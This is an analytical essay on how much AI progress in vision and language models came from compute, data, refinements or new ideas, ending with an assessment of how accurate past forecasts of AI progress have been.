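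Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide the credit between causes. The calculation moves from an old model to a new one by changing the compute, the data and the year, which stands in for methods, one at a time. As with Microsoft's speech system, the gain from each change depends on the order, so the calculation averages over all six possible orders. On this measure, better methods account for 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and compute for 35 percent. Data gets no share because both networks learned from the same images. Scale mattered more in the later years. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large model from 2022, methods account for 42 percent of the improvement, compute for 44 percent and data for 15 percent.

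Neither study separates new ideas from refinements. In the formula, any improvement over time that did not come from compute or data counts as "algorithms", whether it was a new kind of network or a better learning-rate schedule. The estimates also depend heavily on the target accuracy. The halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated with their formula was 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy but under one month at 88 percent, because older methods could hardly reach 88 percent with any amount of compute.

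### Old networks with new training recipes

Retraining an old network shows more directly what refinement contributes. ResNet, the 2015 contest winner, is the natural candidate because researchers kept using it as the baseline for new designs. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, left the 50-layer version unchanged and looked for the best way to train it. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, did the same with a 200-layer version and then made two small changes to the design. Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXt by first improving the training of ResNet-50 and then altering its design step by step until it resembled a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

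| Study | Network | Old recipe | New recipe | With design changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wightman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | – |
| Bello and colleagues | ResNet-200 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.8% | 82.0% |

The new training recipes consist of modest changes. Developers train for longer, distort the training images at random, blend pairs of images together and adjust the learning rate more smoothly. In the ResNet-200 experiment, the recipe produced about three quarters of the total gain. The refinements also depended on one another, so someone who tried longer training or dropout alone would have rejected it. Longer training at first lowered accuracy by half a point because the network began to memorise the images. Dropout, a safeguard against memorising, also lowered accuracy until the researchers weakened another such safeguard.

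Part of the gain came from scale, since the best recipe for ResNet-50 trains for 600 epochs instead of the original 90. But Wightman and colleagues also offer a 100-epoch recipe that uses smaller images, takes a little over half the arithmetic of the original, and still reaches 78.1 percent accuracy. So about two of the 4.3 points required no extra compute.

These results show how an architecture can get credit for gains that came from refinements. A team trains a new design with the latest recipe and compares it with the published score of an old design trained years earlier. Readers then attribute the whole difference to the design. Swin-T, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50, scores 81.3 percent, 5.2 points above ResNet-50's familiar 76.1. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the better recipe closed 2.7 points of that gap, about half. The other changes took their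 network past Swin-T without attention, the operation that many had thought responsible for the transformer's advantage. Each of those changes had appeared in earlier work on convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them.

Training two networks with the same recipe does not make the comparison fully fair, because the recipe may suit one better than the other. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. ResNet-50 scored 79.9 percent to the transformer's 79.6 with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but trailed it by 79.2 to 80.4 with one tuned for DeiT-S. Their best ResNet-50 recipe also lowered a larger transformer's score from 81.8 to 80.4. Older networks tended to gain most from the new recipes, as one would expect if their published scores came from weaker training.

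The most extreme case is metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of similar things close together, for instance photographs of the same kind of bird. Researchers published a series of new loss functions, the formulas that score how wrong a network is during training. Many papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested the methods with the same network and image processing, and tuned them equally carefully. On the bird photographs, networks trained with the contrastive loss found a correct match 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for ArcFace, a method from 2019. Newer methods led on two other datasets, but only by about three or four points.

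Musgrave and colleagues traced the apparent progress to several sources. One widely cited paper used a stronger base network than its rivals, and many papers tuned their settings on the test images. A 2019 paper didn't mention a setting that, according to its own code, added two points. The very low scores for the old methods seem to have come partly from a poor implementation in 2016, because later papers copied those scores without rerunning the methods.

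Across these studies, the public scores reflected overall progress well enough, but researchers credited new designs with gains that came from refinements. As Bello and colleagues put it, novel architectures "monopolize the spotlight". This is some of the best evidence that people undervalue improvements without a new idea, because the experiments hold the design fixed and change only the training. It doesn't establish a bias in how people think, though, because incentives could also explain the misplaced credit. Tuning every old baseline takes time and compute, and a researcher who wants to publish a new design has little reason to do it.

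The refinements may also help less in general than they do on ImageNet. When Wightman and colleagues adapted their retrained ResNet-50 to other image collections, the 4.3-point gain on ImageNet shrank to 0.7 points on plants and animals, 0.2 on cars and zero on flowers. Accuracy on cars and flowers was already above 92 percent, which left little room for improvement, but accuracy on plants and animals was only 73 percent. It would therefore be partly right to discount the ImageNet gain as the product of tuning to one benchmark.

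### Ideas that made scaling possible

Someone might object that these experiments took for granted the idea that made ResNet work, since all the retrained networks were ResNets. Before 2015, adding layers had stopped helping. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one made more errors, even on the images it had trained on. Memorising could not explain this, because it lowers the error on training images. The deeper network had enough capacity to match the shallower one, since it could in principle have copied its layers and let the extra ones pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

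The remedy was the residual connection, which adds a block's input x to its output:

output = x + F(x)

The block now only has to learn a correction F(x), and it can learn to output zero if no correction is needed. With these connections, which add no parameters, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 points. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) notes that accuracy kept rising at 50, 101 and 152 layers.

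This is strong evidence that one new idea determined whether scaling improved results. Without it, adding layers used more compute and made results worse. As with the transformer, nobody can neatly divide the credit for the later gains between the idea and the compute. But the idea amounts to a single addition, and someone judging it only by its size might well have called it a refinement.

The case for convolution is weaker. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of the picture. This helps most when data are scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2022 experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy updated LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern techniques more than halved its error rate without more data or compute, but a tiny vision transformer with the same compute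 did poorly. Much larger vision transformers trained on much larger datasets did outperform standard ResNets, despite having almost no built-in knowledge of images. Convolution was therefore very useful at the scale of 2012, but more data could later replace much of its benefit. Residual connections have lasted better, and transformers use them too.

Vision models today draw on both kinds of progress. In most models that can discuss pictures, a vision transformer turns the image into tokens, which a language model processes together with the text. DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta released in August 2025, has about 7 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as AlexNet. It learned from about 1.7 billion images without human labels, and Meta then used it to train smaller models, including ConvNeXts. Scaling up still required a change of method, because the model's representation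 of fine detail got worse in long training runs. The developers added a new term to the loss function to preserve that detail.

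## How much of language-model progress came from new ideas?

Developers have used far more compute to train language models than to train systems that transcribe speech or label photographs. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, training compute rose roughly 1,600-fold, or a little over fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues use a similar rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable AI models, and Epoch AI estimates fivefold a year for leading language models. At those rates, the compute used in a leading training run doubles every five or six months.

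Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), cites an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by about 30 percent a year. Most of the increase must therefore have come from bigger budgets.

But scale can't explain all of the progress, because newer models do better than older ones trained with the same compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The difference could come from new ideas, refinements or better data, and researchers disagree about the proportions.

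### Where the eight-month estimate comes from

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that Ho led with Tamay Besiroglu. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of English text, and 231 of the models came with all the information they needed. They then fitted a scaling law in which better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had more data:

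loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years since a reference date. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods raise effective compute at a rate of a + b. The researchers estimated this rate at about 0.99 per year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is about 5 to 14 months.

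Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this estimate implies a 22,000-fold total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023, a little over four orders of magnitude. Raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude in the same data. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about three fifths of the growth in effective compute and better methods for two fifths. In the vision studies, methods contributed at least as much as compute until the most recent models.

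Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, when some are well ahead of others. This matters more because compute budgets are probably related to the quality of a developer's methods. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula attributes gains from methods to compute. The opposite pattern would exaggerate the contribution of methods. Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

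The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and Besiroglu's group tried about 90 versions of it, some of which let the exponents differ between architectures or change over time. These fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose. The published results therefore could not show whether methods had improved steadily or whether a few changes had saved a larger share of compute as models grew.

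*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later kept that assumption but used a different approach. It combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. It modelled capability as k × ln(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, it compared models of different sizes within the same family of Meta's open Llama models, since models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But one Llama family gave a factor of 4 and another gave 20, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50.

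### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments, which avoids Whitfill's problem because the same researchers train every model. They described each change of method with a compute-equivalent gain function, f(C). If a model trained with the old method uses C FLOP, a model trained with the new method reaches the same loss with C / f(C). For example, if f(10¹⁸) is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match an old model that took 10¹⁸. Earlier studies mostly used a single number for the gain, but here it can change with C.

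The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component and measures how much worse the result gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid later improvements one at a time. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step from after each layer's main operation to before it. A newer optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments, gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold, and a different activation function gave 1.17-fold. The choice between common learning-rate schedules made less than 5 percent difference.

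The combined gains were smaller than the product of the individual gains. When the researchers undid four of the changes together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the individual gains would give a 3.55-fold loss. The full modern transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older recurrent design, whereas multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing a modern car's components by swapping in old ones would therefore overstate how much each one contributes. Reports on single refinements may mislead in the same way, since each measures its gain with everything else already in place.

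Including generous estimates for other improvements still leaves a large gap. Other research suggests gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts (a design that runs only part of the network for each token), up to 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives 76-fold, whereas the 2024 study implied 22,000-fold, about 290 times as much.

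### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. To lower the loss above the floor from 3.4 to 2.5, an LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much compute. A transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, between the two targets. This agrees well with the researchers' reported advantages of 7.9-fold at the first target and 29-fold at the second, a ratio of about 3.7.

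A transformer without four of the later refinements had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. So the refinements somewhat reduced the compute needed for training at every scale but, unlike the switch from LSTMs to transformers, hardly changed how well the design scaled.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale was the 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In their work on a model called Chinchilla, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The earlier advice did little harm at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues had tested it, but it wasted more compute as training runs grew.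 Their estimate was skewed because they had used small models and left some parameters out of the count.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they treat as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each change can have a percentage share. The transformer's 352-fold gain has a share of ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12, or 72 percent.

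| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The first two changes together make up 88 percent. This offers a different explanation of the eight-month halving time. Byrnes imagines that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up. The 2024 study's approach would still show methods improving every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep growing.

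These shares rest on a long extrapolation. Ho, writing about an earlier version of the paper, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about five orders of magnitude above that. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent either way, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With a less careful way of varying the gap, it ranged from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, quotes a total of 6,930-fold from an earlier version of the paper, about twice the current figure.

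The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The vision experiments showed how easily a new design can look good against a neglected baseline. Still, the transformer and the rebalancing accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so their ranking of causes is more reliable than their estimate of the total gain.

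Mixture-of-experts may belong with these two ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which its benefit also grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. These estimates differ, but both are well above the constant 2-fold gain in the table. If either is right, ordinary refinements account for an even smaller share of the progress.

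### What small changes can add up to

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what refinements can do when many people work on them. It is an open competition, begun in 2024, to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with at most 124 million active parameters, and everyone uses the same data. Each record comes with its code and training curve, so outsiders can see what changed.

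Gundlach (2026) analysed the records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, using Anthropic's model Claude to sort them by type of innovation. The total gain was roughly 30-fold. Nearly all of it came from using fewer arithmetic operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from running the chips more efficiently. Changes to the architecture, such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, contributed the most. Most records beat the previous one by a modest factor, and none of the changes clearly became more valuable with scale.

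The speedrun is therefore an example of rapid progress without anything an outsider would call a breakthrough. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. That is well below the 2024 study's rate of about 2.7-fold, but it would still compound to more than a hundredfold over ten years.

This gain may not fully carry over to large models. Contestants tune everything to one model size and one target, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Gains were slightly larger for small models than for bigger ones. From 2019 to 2023, the years both analyses cover, the speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict a 2.9-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that the speedrun overstates how much transfers, but also that the earlier experiments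 missed some useful innovations.

### The case for better data

Ho doubts that changes to architecture and training can explain all the progress. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. DeepSeek-V3 came out in late 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Ho concludes that much of the gain probably came from better data.

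The argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data draws heavily on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers trained early language models on web pages with little selection, but they now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples and use other models to generate text. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another (the teacher), can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. But that figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho also notes that some studies exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, so distillation may not explain all of it.

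In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument directly by training small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. They used one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which collects pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a much larger crawl. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

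At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the oldest data with the newest raised efficiency 12-fold, and replacing the oldest model recipe with the newest raised it 3.7-fold. When Patel and Han upgraded both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, combining the separate gains would overstate the total, since multiplying them gives 44-fold.

The result supports the data explanation for small models, but Patel and Han doubt that it carries over fully to large ones. A small model has little capacity, and training on bad text wastes it. A large model can absorb more, and heavy filtering may leave too little text to train it without repetition. The result also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks use multiple-choice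 questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han also think better model recipes mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing failures that never arise in small experiments.

Gundlach has another reason to doubt the apparent gain from better data. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense benchmark using fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. The original probably used about 100 billion, but many were repeats because OpenAI trained on a small dataset many times over. Much of the apparent gain in data quality may therefore have come from using more varied text and choosing a better amount of it. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at 2-fold to 4-fold over the period.

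Whichever account is right, very little of this work amounts to a conceptual breakthrough. Filtering web pages and paying for expert examples are refinements, and the larger their share of progress, the smaller the share left for new ideas. The data explanation therefore competes with the finding that one architecture explains most of the gain. The available yearly estimates can't settle the matter, because they measure different things:

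| Source | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | NanoGPT speedrun, same data throughout | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models, newer recipes and data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6-fold |
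| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including later stages | 10-fold |

The lowest rates come from small controlled experiments and the highest from leading models. This could be because methods save more compute at larger scales, because leading developers have better data than the public has, or because they have made large gains in the later stages of training that small experiments leave out. Telling these explanations apart would take controlled experiments at much larger scales, which few people outside the leading companies can afford.

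### How much compute explains at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for advantages that belong to particular companies. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression splits each model's score y into parts:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

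The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions from passing 100 percent. With everything else equal, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, and the company term captures what one developer does consistently better than others. The remainder covers what is specific to a single model.

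Compute accounted for most of the best models' scores. Its share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the leader in the first part of the period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the leader in the last part. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between those two models, while shared improvements in method had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. In a separate calculation, scale alone could account for the whole rise in the top score.

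Compute mattered much less across the full set of models, where it explained 32 percent of the variation in scores. Some companies used their compute far more efficiently than others. Even within a single company, a model near the top of the range for efficiency used compute about 41 times as effectively as one near the bottom. Among the major developers, the smallest model able to reach a modest score of 15 percent needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period. Methods thus greatly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, but developers extended those abilities mostly by using more compute.

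This is compatible with the finding that the transformer explains most gains in efficiency, because the two studies compare different things. By October 2022 nearly every language model was a transformer, so the regression had no LSTMs to compare them with. The coefficient for compute therefore included the benefit of the transformer's steeper scaling curve. An LSTM given 5,000 times more compute would have improved too, but by less. Mertens and colleagues measured how much scale contributed once the transformer was already in use.

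Their data also end early in the history of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that leading models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, and that every model to set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. By another estimate, early reasoning techniques improved results on some benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. But the speed-up began several months before reasoning models appeared, so they cannot be its only cause.

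Reasoning models also depended on earlier scaling. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so makes the approaches that led to them more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Millidge argues that the method began to work partly because ordinary training had produced models that could already solve some problems. Forethought thinks the method's benefit probably grows with scale, though no experiment has measured this as cleanly as the comparison between transformers and LSTMs.

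### What this means for progress without breakthroughs

From 2012 to 2023, raw compute grew by about 7 orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues can account for about 3.5 more from better methods. Compute makes up roughly two thirds of the combined total, the transformer a quarter, the rebalancing of parameters and data 5 percent, and all the other changes in their analysis 4 percent. This estimate leaves out most of the gain from better data, which could be large, and it depends on the extrapolation to 2023 budgets.

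On these numbers, refinements to the transformer added little in this period, at least when measured by training compute, and people who paid them little attention were roughly right. But some refinements mattered in ways this measure doesn't capture, by keeping large training runs stable or making it practical to process long texts.

There is a good case for crediting new ideas with a quarter of the progress if the transformer counts as a conceptual breakthrough, and with almost none of it otherwise. Either way, an observer who watched only for new ideas after 2017 would have seen few and missed that the transformer was becoming more valuable each year.

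## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most forecasts of AI progress give a date or a score without saying what will produce it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead forecast budgets, chip prices and improvements in method separately, which lets others check each part. Cotra deliberately assumed that incremental improvements would come more slowly than the available measurements suggested.

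### How Cotra discounted incremental progress

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world economy. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology such as the amount of computation in a human brain. Better methods lower that requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount of compute a developer can buy. The model finds the year in which a developer can buy enough. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the model gave a 46 percent chance of that happening by 2050. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

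The blog essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reprints Cotra's section on methods, in which she distinguishes "relatively incremental and steady progress" in architectures and learning algorithms from breakthroughs that would make an impossible training run feasible. For incremental progress, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. A review of six other areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened these figures, and according to Hadshar, the model's halving times range from 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological comparison.

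Over five years, the difference is large:

| Rate of improvement in methods | Compute saved over five years |
|---|---|
| Halving every 2 to 3.5 years (Cotra) | 2.7- to 5.7-fold |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 13-fold |
| Threefold a year (Epoch AI's later estimate) | 243-fold |

Cotra's adjustment therefore accounts for a factor of 2.4 to 5. The remaining factor of 18 was already missing from the image-recognition data she started with. Alexander attributes this to the choice of target, because matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and methods save more compute on hard tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's computer vision results fit that explanation, since the halving time they found was much shorter at higher target accuracies.

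Cotra discounted incremental progress because she was unsure whether the measurements would transfer to a transformative model, not because the progress lacked new ideas. Large groups of researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure how the cost of training it fell. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that she had spent less time on methods than on any other part of her forecasting model.

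### How the error compounds

Alexander writes that effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year but actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 figure appears to be a slip, because the same essay gives it as Epoch AI's estimate for raw compute alone and multiplies it by a threefold gain from methods to get 10.7. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), apparently the analysis behind the comparison, has a wider gap, with growth of about 2.5-fold a year assumed and 12-fold measured. The 2.5 comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's.

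At the assumed rate of 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 98-fold in five years. At the measured rate of 12-fold a year, it grows about 249,000-fold, or 2,500 times as much. The assumed rate would take thirteen and a half years to produce the same growth. Even the essay's narrower pair of figures would leave a 230-fold gap after five years.

These comparisons assume that Epoch AI's figure for methods is correct, but it is one of several estimates. The experiments on small language models found gains of only about 1.6-fold a year. If that rate held at the frontier, Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold would have been about right, and Cotra's only mistake on methods would have been lowering that rate. The estimates for leading models are higher, so her forecast was probably too low by more than that, but nobody can say by how much.

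Epoch AI's growth rates also change the forecast date less than Alexander suggests. He credits them with the whole shift in Davidson's model to AGI (AI that can do any cognitive task) in 2030. By Crox's account, they move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift, to about 2030, comes from assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, a change Crox calls more debatable. That assumption lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Neither Cotra's forecast date nor Davidson's has arrived, so only the inputs to their forecasts can be checked for accuracy.

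According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing approaches, without discovering a new paradigm. It still assumes much slower growth than Epoch AI later measured, so its error can't have come from assuming that a breakthrough was needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who criticized Cotra's method, made nearly the opposite mistake. He expected transformative AI sooner than she did, partly because he thought researchers would find a new paradigm if the current one took until the 2050s. Alexander thinks that no such paradigm has appeared and that Yudkowsky's earlier date now looks better because scaling produced results quickly. Someone who counts reasoning models as a new paradigm would disagree. Either way, a forecaster can get close to the right date for the wrong reason, so an accurate date is weak evidence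 that the forecaster understood what would drive progress.

### Tournaments and surveys

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent. Google's Minerva achieved that score. It was an existing large language model trained further on mathematical text, and it answered each problem many times and chose its most frequent answer. These methods are mostly scale and refinement, so the error is consistent with the suspicion that people underestimate such progress. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on another benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could handle images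 deliberately altered to fool them.

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on existential risks, though not all of them on AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute's later article, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on MATH, on the broad test MMLU and on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

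The tournament also asked about some of the inputs to Cotra's model, so its errors can be roughly sorted by cause:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| Computation per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 | Both too low by 2023 |
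| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (image recognition only) | 9 months (image recognition only) |

The forecasts and most of the later evidence come from Hadshar, and the cost of GPT-4.5 is an Epoch AI estimate that Crox cites. Cotra's forecast for computation per dollar is her 2022 revision, which allowed for the discounts that large companies get, while the tournament asked about retail prices.

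The superforecasters made their worst error on spending, the purest case of scale. GPT-4.5 came out two months after their deadline and cost more than eleven times what they had expected. Many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. They also expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Cotra's forecast, made two years earlier, was too high by a factor of about 2.5. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gives a median date of about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly.

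The forecasters' inputs to Cotra's model imply a 35 percent chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070, but they gave transformative AI itself a less than 4 percent chance of arriving by then. Hadshar notes that they would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. Some may have thought that compute alone would not be enough, which would be a case of discounting progress made without conceptual breakthroughs. Others may simply have doubted that any technology could make the world economy grow by 15 percent in a year, as the definition of transformative AI required. It is too early to know whether they were wrong.

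Forecasts about mathematics were further off. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

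The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, asked a similar question less than a year after the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 6 percent a year, so the experts would have thought a solution within thirteen months unlikely but not astonishing. They were much closer than the researchers surveyed in 2024, although LEAP's condition was easier to meet because it included substantial help.

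### Todd's own errors

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts, including Todd's own, with the results. The table shows the main forecasts and results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
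| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most panellists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
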